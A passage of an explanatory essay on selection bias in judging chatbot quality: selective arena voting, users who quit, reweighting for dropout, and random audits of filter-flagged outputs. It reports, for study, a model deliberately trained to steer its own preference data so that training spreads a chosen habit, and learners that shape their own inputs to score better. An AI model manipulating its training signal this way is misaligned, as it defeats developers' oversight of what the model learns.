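Weighting can also amplify noise. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models it examined moved by five places. The skimmers in the example cast a fifth of the votes but carry half of the weight after correction. If they picked answers at random, the corrected win rate would be 45%, closer to a tie than the readers' 40%. That would correctly estimate how all users would vote, but it would be a worse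 guide to which answer is better.

### When the verdict affects who votes

Sometimes people who prefer one of the answers are simply more likely to vote. The ratio of voting rates then distorts the result just as the ratio of rating rates distorts thumbs ratings. If v₁ is the chance that someone who prefers the new answer votes, and v₀ the chance for someone who prefers the old one, then

recorded log-odds = true log-odds + log(v₁ / v₀)

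If users are evenly split between two models but those who prefer the new model's answers vote twice as often, the new model gets 67% of the votes. On the rating scale that chess and Arena use, that gives it a lead of about 120 points over an equally good model.

Randomising the order of the answers helps if the voting rates depend on position. Suppose people who prefer the left-hand answer vote 6% of the time and those who prefer the right-hand answer vote 3% of the time, perhaps because the left-hand button is easier to reach. If the new version's true win rate is 60%, it gets 75% of the votes when it is on the left and 43% when it is on the right. If it appears on each side equally often, it gets exactly 60% of all votes.

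Randomizing the order of the two answers does not correct the bias that arises when voting rates depend on the answers themselves. Users who prefer the new version may vote more because its warmer answers make them more willing to help, whichever side of the screen those answers appear on. On compar:IA, the model on one side won 49.94% of decisive votes, which is good evidence against a position effect but does not show whether users who prefer some models vote more than users who prefer others.

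The votes themselves may give no sign of the problem. Suppose everyone who prefers model i's answer votes at the same rate vᵢ, whichever model it was up against. The recorded log-odds for i against j are then

(sᵢ + log vᵢ) − (sⱼ + log vⱼ)

When people's voting rates depend on which answer they prefer, the votes still follow a Bradley-Terry model, but each answer's score is shifted by the logarithm of the voting rate among people who prefer it. The shifted scores fit the recorded votes as well as the true scores would fit a complete set, so no test of fit can detect the error. A reward model trained on these votes includes the same shift in its reward, and training on that reward favours answers whose supporters vote more often. Correcting the scores therefore requires the ratio of voting rates from another source.

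### When only strong preferences become votes

People may also skip the vote when they have no strong preference. Suppose a user's preference for the new answer equals its score minus the old answer's score, plus the logistic noise that Bradley-Terry assumes, and the user votes only if the result is above 1 or below −1. With a true score gap of 0.5, the new answer would win 62% of the time if everyone voted. Instead, 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 38%, of users vote for the new answer, 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 18%, vote for the old one, and the other 44% don't vote. The new answer's win rate among the votes cast is 67%.

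Raising the threshold exaggerates the gap further, but never beyond twice its true size, which here would be a win rate of 73%. For a single pair, the better answer stays ahead as long as the threshold is the same in both directions.

An average over many prompts is less reliable because it can favor the worse version. Suppose the new version has a gap of +0.6 on 80% of prompts and −3 on the other 20%, where it makes serious mistakes. Its true win rate is 53%. If people vote only when their feeling is stronger than 2, the new version gets 44% of the votes, because few people vote on the prompts where it is slightly better. Post-stratifying by type of prompt puts it ahead again, but overestimates its win rate at 59%, because the votes still exaggerate the margin within each type.

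A logged reaction such as reading time can help only as far as it captures how strongly people feel. A tie button helps more, because it lets indifferent users record a vote. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a model by Rao and Kupper in which the better answer wins only if the difference exceeds a threshold. If everyone in the example with the gap of 0.5 pressed a button, the company would see 38% wins, 18% losses and 44% ties. The log-odds of winning are −0.5 and those of not losing are 1.5. Their midpoint is the true gap, 0.5, and half the distance between them is the threshold, 1. Simpler treatments of ties are close but not exact. Dropping the ties gives 67% again, and counting each as half a win gives 60%.

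Most people who don't vote probably had something else to do. In a product where 2% of people vote, treating the rest as ties would make nearly all users look almost indifferent between the two answers.

Even recorded ties may not mean that the models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predict a tie better than how close the two models' ratings are. An analyst who uses a threshold should therefore let it vary with the kind of question. The paper also found that ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 1% to 3%, across four rating systems and three datasets.

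### Who votes in public arenas

Visitors to an arena come to compare models, so they vote far more often than users of an ordinary product. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes and reactions on its arena by February 2026. The site also encourages voting by revealing the models' names only afterwards. But voters are unpaid, and Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection affects the ranking and that positions are only indicative. The population of visitors may also be changing quickly, because the researchers expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a digital skills programme.

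This is difficult to correct because compar:IA doesn't require accounts, which leaves little information about voters to use for weighting. Users also chose the two models themselves in 19% of the decisive French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, so those match-ups don't meet the random-assignment condition of the theorem behind mediator reweighting. The public data do include conversation turns without a vote. Zilinskas and colleagues dropped them, as most studies of voting do, but an analyst could use them to find out which prompts and answers attract votes.

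The large Arena log from 2023 and 2024 offers no such chance, since every battle in it ended in a vote. Over a third of those votes favoured neither answer, with 18.7% marked as ties and 17.0% as "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, mostly replacing votes that picked a winner. It also rose among returning users.

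A rising standard changes which comparisons end with a winner, so it matters to anyone who drops such votes. It seems to have done little harm in 2024. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat over the period, with an uncertainty of about 2 points either way, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had dropped by up to 9 points during 2023, but that estimate is based on much less data.

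Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that people became harder to please. Without data on the abandoned battles, it is difficult to rule out that satisfied visitors gradually stopped voting. That would also raise the share of "both are bad" votes, and the same person's voting could change in this way over time.

Arena votes also come disproportionately from enthusiasts. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on the unchanged models, so counting each vote equally can give a different win rate from counting each voter equally. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that different groups of Arena voters often prefer opposite models, so the win rate also depends on who votes. A developer can control the mix of voters by recruiting them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes the HUMAINE leaderboard, for which researchers paid 23,404 people from 22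 demographic groups in Britain and the United States. Those people had still volunteered for paid studies, but their opinion of the answers didn't determine whether they voted.

### Most pairs of answers occur only once

For a win rate, the company needs the shares of readers and skimmers across all comparisons between the two versions, and its logs supply them. The reward function is harder because it needs the shares for each particular pair of answers:

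P(Y=1 | pair) = Σₗ P(Y=1 | pair, L=l, S=1) × P(L=l | pair)

Usually the two answers are seen only by the person who wrote the prompt, who either reads or skims them. The company can't tell from one person what share of people would have skimmed that pair, so it has to predict the share from other pairs, for example by modeling how skimming depends on the length of the answers. It also has to model how readers and skimmers vote, then average the predictions for the two groups.

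A re-weighting correction should average the predicted probabilities, not the scores. If half of the users are evenly split on a pair (a score gap of 0) and the other half prefer the better answer 98% of the time (a gap of 4), then 74% of all users prefer the better answer. Averaging the gaps to 2 would give 88%. The combined preferences of mixed groups often don't follow a Bradley-Terry model even if each group's do, so the choice of weights still matters after the correction.

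Inverse probability weighting works without a model of who skims. The company divides each vote's training penalty by the estimated chance that someone with that reaction to that kind of pair votes, as CausalRM does with clicks and upvotes. In the example, a reader's vote counts 12.5 times and a skimmer's 50 times. The company still has to learn the voting rates from other pairs.

The developer has to average over reading time during training or in a separate step, even if the reward model takes reading time as an input. The developer uses the model to score answers that nobody has read yet, so there is no reading time to enter.

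### Who writes the prompt and who judges the answers

Mediator reweighting also assumes that the treatment is unrelated to what people would prefer. A site can guarantee this for the models by drawing them at random, but not for the text, because the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what a reward model needs to predict preferences for new text. They treat the prompt and the two answers as the treatment and the vote as the outcome. They require consistency, as mediator reweighting does, and *unconfoundedness*, which means that nothing unmeasured affects both which texts people judge and what they prefer. Positivity would require every combination of texts to have some chance of occurring, which is infeasible, so they replace it with *latent positivity*, which requires only that every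 combination of the relevant features, such as accuracy and length, can occur.

In one example of confounding, medical experts ask about specialised topics and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their votes may predict that everyone likes jargon in answers on those topics. This would happen even if every user voted, so weighting for selection doesn't correct it. The error doesn't affect the win rate in ordinary use, where the experts will keep asking the specialised questions, but it becomes a problem when the developer applies the reward to other people's questions.

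To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which some labels favour the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. When the labellers' aim always matched the type of prompt, none of the reward models did much better than guessing at predicting how people with one aim would judge the other type of prompt. Accuracy was just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. It rose when the researchers mixed the prompts and aims, and also when they used a network designed to ignore the type of prompt. But they gave the models each labeller's aim, which a company rarely knows about its users.

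Another experiment varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training pairs. In a test where the two features diverged, the reward model predicted 64.5% of preferences when trained with no correlation and 57.8% when trained with a correlation of 0.9. Selective voting could strengthen such correlations. If one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, many users will find the choice close and skip it, so the remaining votes will come mostly from pairs where one answer is better in both ways.

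*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the published correction closest to mediator reweighting. Its method trains the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it works out the preference in each context, such as an aim or a Reddit community, and averages over the contexts with the same weights for every pair. It excludes post-treatment variables because adjusting for them can create false associations.

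That exclusion is right for their formula, because using common weights for a post-treatment factor causes the error in the finished-task example. It doesn't rule out a formula with separate weights for each pair. The weights in their formula also define a target that a developer might not want, because when there are only a few contexts, each counts equally, however many users it has.

### When the model shapes the comparisons

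Developers often collect votes on answers written by the model they are about to train. The model then affects which answers are compared, as well as who votes on them. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated how much harm this can do, using a model they had trained to misbehave. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time, and otherwise gave a poor answer that didn't mention it.

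The researchers sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and kept the best and worst of each four as a training pair. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one without the word "AI". Yet in 41.21% of the pairs the winner mentioned AI and the loser didn't, while the reverse was true of only 0.12%. Human judges produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. A reward model trained on the pairs gave the higher score to the answer that mentioned AI in 77% of new cases where the content was otherwise similar. A language model trained further on that reward mentioned AI in practically every answer. The same approach also amplified brand promotion, sexism and talk of self-preservation when the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers.

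Every pair in this experiment had a label, so there was no selective voting to correct and every selection weight would be 1. The data lacked good answers without the word, which violates latent positivity. Weighting the rare pairs more heavily would hardly help. There were about six of them, each would need about 340 times the weight of a common pair, and they would still provide little evidence of how people compare two equally good answers.

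Hahm and colleagues also tried three reward models designed to resist this kind of error. With one, the word still spread to every answer. The other two limited it to 59% and 67% of answers, but quality improved much less. Collecting fresh comparisons after each round of training suppressed the word by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly. It is still unknown whether ordinary training produces such a link between quality and an unwanted habit. A developer who suspects such a link can write or generate pairs of answers that differ only in the habit and ask people to judge them.

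## Users who stop using the model

Users who stop using the assistant add no further conversations to the logs, unlike users who keep using it but ignore requests to vote. Those who stop are often the ones it served badly, so measured quality can rise month after month even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant. It satisfies 600 of them 90% of the time and the other 400, who have harder tasks, 40% of the time. Each month, 95% of the first group keep using it, but only 50% of the second group do.

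| Months since start | Well-served group | Badly served group | Average satisfaction of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 70% |
| 1 | 570 | 200 | 77% |
| 2 | 542 | 100 | 82% |
| 3 | 514 | 50 | 86% |

New users don't solve the problem. If another 1,000 people with the same mix join every month, the user base eventually settles at 12,000 from the first group and 800 from the second, with an average satisfaction of 87%.

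Anthropic (2026) found that, in a week of Claude conversations from February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, with Claude judging success. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after further controls for model, use case and country. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice. It also names survivorship bias as a possible cause, because its data leave out people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

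Departures could easily produce a gap of that size. If the badly served group in the example kept 88% of its members each month instead of 50%, average satisfaction would rise from 70% to 75% in six months even if no one learned anything. Comparing people within the same task doesn't rule this out, since those who fail at a task may be the ones who leave.

### How many users leave, and what counts as leaving

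Estimates of how many users leave vary widely depending on which users are counted. Apptopia (2026) put Claude's 30-day churn, the share of users lost in 30 days, at 46% for all users and 20% for the heaviest users. Card data in Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* show that nearly 85% of Anthropic's paying customers were still paying after one quarter. ChatGPT kept 89% of its paying customers after one quarter and 74% after three quarters, when most paid AI tools had kept only 20% to 40%. *State of AI* (2026) found that most groups of new users on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, shrank quickly. Even some of the most loyal groups had kept only about 40% of their members by the fifth month.

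Departures bias measured quality only if satisfied and dissatisfied users leave at different rates. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket et al., 2026) provides some evidence on that difference from the logs of Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. First-time users who ran into an error had a 10% chance of coming back, compared with 53% for those whose first attempt worked.

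Ordinary lapses in quality mattered much less. The return rate was 62.3% after reports that a language model rated as high quality and 54.7% after reports it rated as low quality. If 70% of users got good reports, one round of departures at those rates would raise their share of the remaining users to only 73%, though the effect would build up if the same people kept getting bad reports.

Some users who stop using a model later return. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) counts a user as retained in any month in which they use the tool, even after months of absence. *State of AI* uses a similar definition, and some of its groups of DeepSeek users grew again after shrinking. An analyst can either count users as gone from their first inactive month and ignore later returns, or estimate the chance that a user is active in each month,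 including the chance that an absent user comes back.

A user's log may end even though they still use the model. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the ChatGPT histories of 36 students. Each history ends when the student donated it, so a student who kept using ChatGPT afterwards looks the same as one who quit.

### Weighting one month at a time

Statisticians call an outcome *censored* when observation stops before they can see it. *Analysis of Semiparametric Regression Models for Repeated Outcomes* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1995) sets out a correction for studies that follow people over time, such as patients taking the HIV drug zidovudine. Its *inverse probability of censoring weights* extend the single-period weights from the finished-task example to gradual dropout.

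Suppose the company wants to know how well a version of the model would serve everyone who started in month 1 if they were all still using it in month 3. Let Rₜ be 1 if a user is active in month t, and let Hₜ be their logged history through month t, including their version, country, failed tasks and complaints.

The people active in month 2 can represent everyone who started if each counts 1 / P(R₂=1 | H₁) times. Similarly, the people active in month 3 can represent everyone active in month 2 if each counts 1 / P(R₃=1 | R₂=1, H₂) times. To represent everyone who started, a person active in month 3 needs both weights, so the analyst multiplies them:

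W = 1 / [ P(R₂=1 | H₁) × P(R₃=1 | R₂=1, H₂) ]

Each additional month adds a factor to the denominator. The estimate for a version is the average outcome of its remaining users, weighted by W.

The separation condition now has to hold every month. It requires that, among active users with the same version and history, the model would have served those about to leave as well in later months, on average, as those who stay. Positivity requires that some users with each history stay.

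In the invented figures below, 10,000 people start using one version of the model, and half of them have a task fail in month 1. After a month without a failure, 80% of users stay, compared with 50% after a month with one.

| Failure in month 1? | Failure in month 2? | Active in month 2 | Active in month 3 | Chance of staying | Weight | Satisfied in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3,000 | 2,400 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1.5625 | 2,160 (90%) |
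| No | Yes | 1,000 | 500 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 2.5 | 300 (60%) |
| Yes | No | 1,000 | 800 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 2.5 | 480 (60%) |
| Yes | Yes | 1,500 | 750 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | 150 (20%) |

Of the 4,450 people still active in month 3, 3,090 are satisfied, or 69%. The weighted number of satisfied users is

2,160 × 1.5625 + 300 × 2.5 + 480 × 2.5 + 150 × 4 = 5,925.

The weights add up to the original 10,000 people, so the corrected figure is 59%. Much of the correction comes from the 750 people who stayed despite failures in both months. They make up 17% of the remaining users but represent 30% of the original users.

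### Why failures and complaints belong in the history

An analyst who avoids post-treatment factors might weight only on facts fixed before month 1. If none of these facts predicts who leaves, everyone gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 69%. Also weighting on failures in month 1 lowers the estimate to 63%, and adding failures in month 2 lowers it to 59%.

As with mediator reweighting, a version still gets credit for having fewer failures, as long as the analyst estimates separately for each version how likely users are to stay. An ordinary regression of satisfaction on version and past failures would repeat the common-weights mistake from the finished-task example.

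Inactivity can also predict which users will leave. Among Asta's first-time users, those who clicked on nothing were the least likely to return. Churn from the tool for finding papers was about a tenth higher when a response took more than a minute.

The history should also include how much each person uses the model. Ammari and colleagues found that students who got more wrong or inconsistent answers in one week used ChatGPT less the next, yet students with more such answers also kept using it longer. They attribute the second finding to students who persist and get the errors fixed. But their models use counts of these answers, and students who ask more questions see more errors. An analyst who logs failures but not attempts could therefore wrongly conclude that failures make people stay. Their model of how long students stayed also fits 23 factors to only 36 students, so its estimates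 deserve little trust.

With more than a few months of data, there are too many possible histories for a table, so the analyst needs a regression that predicts who stays. *Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation for Incomplete Data* calls the approach elegant but notes that it depends on specifying such a regression. The weights can also become huge. Someone with a 50% chance of staying each month who lasts a year would get a weight of 4,096.

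A common remedy is to stabilise the weights. For treatments that change over time, UC Davis' *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments* gives the stabilised weight as the overall chance of a treatment divided by its chance given the person's history. For dropout, the numerator is the overall chance of staying. This numerator cancels out of a simple weighted average like the one above, but it can make estimates more precise when one statistical model covers several months or versions.

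### When the weights fail

Some bad experiences don't show up in chat transcripts. *MonitrLLM* (2026) compared transcripts with users' own reports and found that a conversation can look successful while the user is coping with a model they know to be unreliable. One participant stopped after a long coding session because more troubleshooting felt like too much work.

Suppose 1,000 users have identical logs that show no failures, but half of them have caught the assistant inventing facts. Of those 500, 40% stay, and next month the assistant satisfies 50% of those who stayed. Of the other 500, 90% stay, and it satisfies 90% of them. Satisfaction would be 70% if everyone stayed and these rates held, but it is 78% among the users who remain. Re-weighting by the logs leaves the estimate at 78%, because identical logs give every remaining user the same weight.

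Weighting also fails when everyone with a particular history leaves. If nobody stayed after failures in both months, the data would include no one to represent the 3,000 users with that history. Weighting the users who did stay gives 76% satisfaction, but only for the other 7,000. Satisfaction among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 53% to 83%. A regression might hide this gap by estimating a small chance of staying for the 3,000, even though none of them stayed.

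Users who switch to a competitor are a further problem because the developer usually can't see what else they use. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed a panel of Americans through their email receipts from December 2025 to June 2026. Of those who paid for both services at the start, 72.5% still paid for ChatGPT after six months, compared with 80.4% of the other ChatGPT subscribers. Of the group that started with both, 24.7% kept only Claude and 5.0% kept only ChatGPT. About 92% of this group still paid for Claude, so most of those who dropped ChatGPT were still paying for an assistant.

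YipitData warns that these figures don't establish that Claude caused the cancellations. Even so, a Claude subscription predicts who leaves ChatGPT, and it probably also predicts how satisfied people are with ChatGPT, since subscribers can compare the two. That makes it an unlogged common cause of departure and satisfaction. The bias could go in either direction. If the most skilled users move to a rival first, the model may serve the remaining users less well.

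People who use several AI products may never leave a model entirely, even if they stop using it for some tasks. Someone who takes their coding questions to a rival but still asks for recipes looks like a satisfied, active user. A developer can partly deal with this by defining departure separately for each kind of task, so that this user counts as having stopped using the model for coding.

Switching between providers may be becoming more common. The investment firm a16z (2025) reported that for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of weekly ChatGPT users visited another major provider. By mid-2026, according to a Sensor Tower report covered by The American Bazaar (2026), people had become more willing to switch, often because of specific events such as OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense, which set off a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls. These departures have little to do with answer quality,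 but they can still bias an estimate of it if the people who object to the contract also bring different tasks from other users.

### What quality means for someone who has left

The correction estimates how well the model would serve people who no longer use it. Quality can reasonably be defined in other ways, and the month 3 figures in the opening example differ greatly depending on the definition.

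| Meaning of quality | Figure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction of current users | 86% |
| Satisfaction of everyone who started, had they all stayed | 70% |
| Average experience of each starter while they used the model | 70% |
| Share of starters who are still active and satisfied | 48% |
| Satisfaction in the worst-served group | 40% |

The current-user figure suits a company that wants to know how its current customers are doing, but using it to choose between versions rewards driving people away. Suppose a new version satisfies the second group only 20% of the time, and only 20% of that group stay each month. Its satisfaction rate across everyone who started would be 62%, compared with 70% for the old version. After three months, though, the rate among its remaining users would be 90%, compared with 86% for the old version.

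Asking how people would have fared had they stayed removes that reward. The question makes sense for someone who left in frustration and still has the same work to do, but less sense for a student who has graduated and has no more coursework. Medical statisticians similarly distinguish a patient who stops coming to appointments but still has a blood pressure from one who has died.

Averaging each person's experience while they used the model avoids the hypothetical. In the example, this also gives 70%, because each group's satisfaction never changes. But someone who quit after one bad week contributes only that week, even if the model later improves. The 70% figure also assumes that each person counts once. Counting every month of use equally raises it to 77%, because satisfied people stay longer.

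Counting only starters who are still active and satisfied as successes treats every departure as a failure. In an A/B test, random assignment keeps this comparison valid without any guesses about what would have happened to the people who left. However, the assistant scores lower when someone finishes a thesis and no longer needs it, and higher when the company makes subscriptions hard to cancel.

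Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, judge a model by its worst-served group. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off as well off as possible. They acknowledge the standard objections, including that this rule is extremely averse to risk and that it might be enough to give extra weight to gains for badly off people.

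For a release decision, the best of these seems to be the estimated average had every user stayed, provided the company also reports the share of starters who are still active. If a version drives people away, that share falls, and their leaving doesn't raise the average.

### Retraining on the users who remain

Losing users matters more when a developer trains the next model on data from current users. After three months, the badly served group in the opening example has fallen from 40% of users to 9%. Training for good average performance will then give that group's tasks less weight, which may drive away more of its members.

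Hashimoto and colleagues describe this loop with a simple equation. If group k has λₖ users and an average error of Rₖ, then in the next round it has

λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

users, where bₖ is the number of new arrivals and ν(Rₖ) is the share who stay, which falls as the error rises. The opening example keeps that share fixed, but with retraining it changes every round.

Even two groups that start out equally large and equally well served can become unequal in size. In one of their examples, one group wants the answer −1 and the other wants 1, but the model must give everyone the same number. Training on squared error picks the average, which is 0 while the groups are equal. With their retention function, 37% of each group stays when the answer is 0. But if chance makes one group slightly larger, the average shifts towards it and more of the other group leaves. Their equation implies that a small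 shift grows by about 10% a round. In another simulation, a classifier started out accurate for both groups, but after 500 rounds of retraining one group had almost disappeared.

The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which drops cases with small errors during training and gives extra weight to those with the largest. It doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. In the classifier simulation, it kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%. But it can't distinguish a neglected minority from bad data, because both produce large errors.

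The researchers also tested the idea on people, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixes of tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. A thousand crowdworkers typed out tweets in one dialect or the other, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. Among those typing African-American English tweets, robust training raised the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%, while the other group did slightly worse. The researchers only simulated the repeated rounds, and people who say they would stop using a system may not do so.

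*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) simulated models that had to satisfy various fairness rules in each round. Under several of these rules, even the group with more new arrivals could end up marginalised if the smaller group was easier to serve, because shifting the user base towards the smaller group lowered the average error. A rule requiring equal error in both groups kept both in the user base.

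Applying censoring weights to the training data may be another remedy when the model is retrained. In the opening example, each of the 50 remaining members of the badly served group would count 8 times and each member of the other group about 1.2 times, which restores the original 60:40 mix. The weighting has to start while some members of the badly served group remain.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system would exploit changes it causes in its own inputs to improve its score. They call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. The term includes both changing people's interests and driving people away. For example, a recommender that has to predict clicks can do better by predicting more accurately or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

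In one set of small tests, a learner could sacrifice some accuracy now to make its later task easier. Learners almost never did this under ordinary training. They did it more often under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own later task easier scored well and were copied, though nobody had asked for that behaviour.

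In a simulated news recommender, the user base typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made the user base change faster and users' interests drift further. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these shifts into the simulation, so the results can't show how often real recommenders cause them. They also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender.

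A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version scores best among current users runs a similar selection process. It would choose the new version, with 90% satisfied users, over the old one, with 86%, even if no one intended to drive users away.

Parts of the loop have been observed in today's language models. Asta's users left after errors, and OpenAI trained its GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings. But new users can outnumber those who leave. Anthropic reported that the share of Claude conversations about personal matters rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because more casual users were signing up. This suggests that Claude's user base was probably broadening, regardless of who was leaving. Such growth can hide a decline in one group of users until sign-ups slow down. To test for the loop, a developer could compare the people who left before each retraining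 with those who joined, then check whether the next model does worse on the tasks that the departed users brought.

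## Reviewers who see only flagged outputs

When users leave, the logs contain nothing about how well the model would have served them later. Human review has a similar gap, because reviewers usually read only the outputs that an automatic filter has flagged. They may find many bad answers without learning how many the filter missed. But the unflagged outputs exist, so the company can fill this gap by having people read some of them.

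### Why the count can fall when quality hasn't changed

Suppose an assistant produces 100,000 outputs. A filter flags 2,000, and reviewers read all 2,000. The outcome, Y, is now 1 for a bad output and 0 for an acceptable one. The flag is a post-treatment factor, L, because it depends on what the model wrote.

| Outputs | Number | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
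| Unflagged and never reviewed | 98,000 | 490 | 0.5% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,090 | 1.09% |

The company sees only the row for flagged outputs, so its 30% is only the share of flagged outputs that are bad. Dividing the 600 flagged bad outputs by all 100,000 outputs gives 0.6%, but that assumes every unflagged output is good.

The share of bad outputs that the filter catches can differ between model versions, so the company can't assume that a change in the count reflects a change in quality, as it could if the share were constant. Suppose a new version also produces 1,090 bad outputs, but the filter flags only 363 of them because they look different from the mistakes it was built to detect. The count falls by 39.5% although the new version is no better.

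Weighting can't correct this. Flagged outputs are always reviewed, so they get a weight of 1, but the weight for an unflagged output would be one divided by zero, and there are no reviewed cases to apply it to. Positivity fails for 98% of the outputs. Any number of the 98,000 unflagged outputs could be bad, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 98.6%. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires outside knowledge of the filter.

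Reviewing only flagged cases also makes the filter look better than it is. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against published guidelines, using four methods of searching them. People reviewed all 606 flagged claims and identified 59 distinct errors. The four search methods together had necessarily caught all 59, because the reviewers looked for errors only among flagged claims.

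### A random audit of the unflagged outputs

The repair is to draw some unflagged outputs at random and review those too. If the company audits 2,000 of the 98,000, it can expect to find about 10 bad ones. Each audited output stands for 49, so 10 bad ones scale up to 490. The overall rate is then

P(flagged) × P(bad | flagged) + P(unflagged) × P(bad | unflagged and audited) = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 1.09%.

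This is mediator reweighting with the flag as L. The random draw guarantees the separation condition, because an output's quality can't affect whether the company picks it. For ratings and votes, that condition was an assumption nobody could check.

The estimate of 490 missed outputs is imprecise because it depends on so few bad outputs. Its standard error is about 155. If an audit finds 10 bad outputs, the 95% interval is roughly 235 to 900 missed outputs, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.5%.

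Each version needs its own audit. If the company reused the old version's 0.5% for the new one, it would estimate 363 + 490 = 853 bad outputs and still report a 22% improvement. With separate audits of 2,000 outputs each, the estimated difference between the versions would be correct on average, but its standard error would be about 243, too large to rule out a real fall of 237, the drop in the flagged count. Halving the standard error would require auditing about 8,000 outputs per version.

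Masimov and colleagues carried out a small audit of this kind. Of the 606 flagged claims, 284 were real errors. To look for missed errors, a stronger model rejudged 300 accepted claims and disputed 11 of them. A physician then reviewed all 11, along with 89 of the other 289 chosen at random, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 were wrong and two of the 89. Counting each group by its share of the 300 gives an error rate of 3.2%, against 5% if the 100 reviews are simply pooled. (The paper says that pooling would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but its own counts give a factor of 1.6.)

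If the 3.2% rate holds for all 14,274 accepted claims, the checker missed about 452 errors, with an interval from 95 to 963. That is probably more than the 284 it caught, though the interval includes numbers below 284. The interval may also be too narrow, because many of the claims are copies of one another, since each answer went through all four search methods. Two of the five errors the physician found were the same wrong heart-rate threshold.

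AI reviewers, such as those in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, can check everything the filter discarded, while human reviewers can normally read only a sample.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. Doctors perform a biopsy mainly on patients whose test was positive, so researchers seldom learn whether the others have the disease. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented study of 500 patients.

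| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of the 55 with the disease, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. For each scan result, Begg and Greenes take the proportion of biopsied patients who had the disease and apply it to all patients with that result. That gives 67 detected cases out of 117, a sensitivity of 57%.

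For the assistant, let F be the estimated number of bad outputs among those flagged and U the estimated number among those unflagged. The filter's sensitivity is F / (F + U) = 600 / 1,090, or 55%. Someone who pooled the 2,000 flagged outputs with the 2,000 audited ones would calculate it as 600 / 610, or 98%.

The correction requires that, among cases with the same flag, whether a case is checked is unrelated to whether it is bad. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the estimated share of positive-scan patients who have the disease is unbiased if the scan result alone determines who gets checked, but not if doctors also act on other information about the patient.

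A company breaks this condition if it audits unflagged outputs because someone complained about them. Suppose reviewers read 500 such outputs and find 50 bad. Applying that 10% rate to all 98,000 unflagged outputs would give 9,800 bad ones, twenty times the true number. Logging complaints as another factor doesn't help if the reviewers read no unflagged outputs without a complaint, because positivity fails for that group. The same formula works if they read a random sample from each group.

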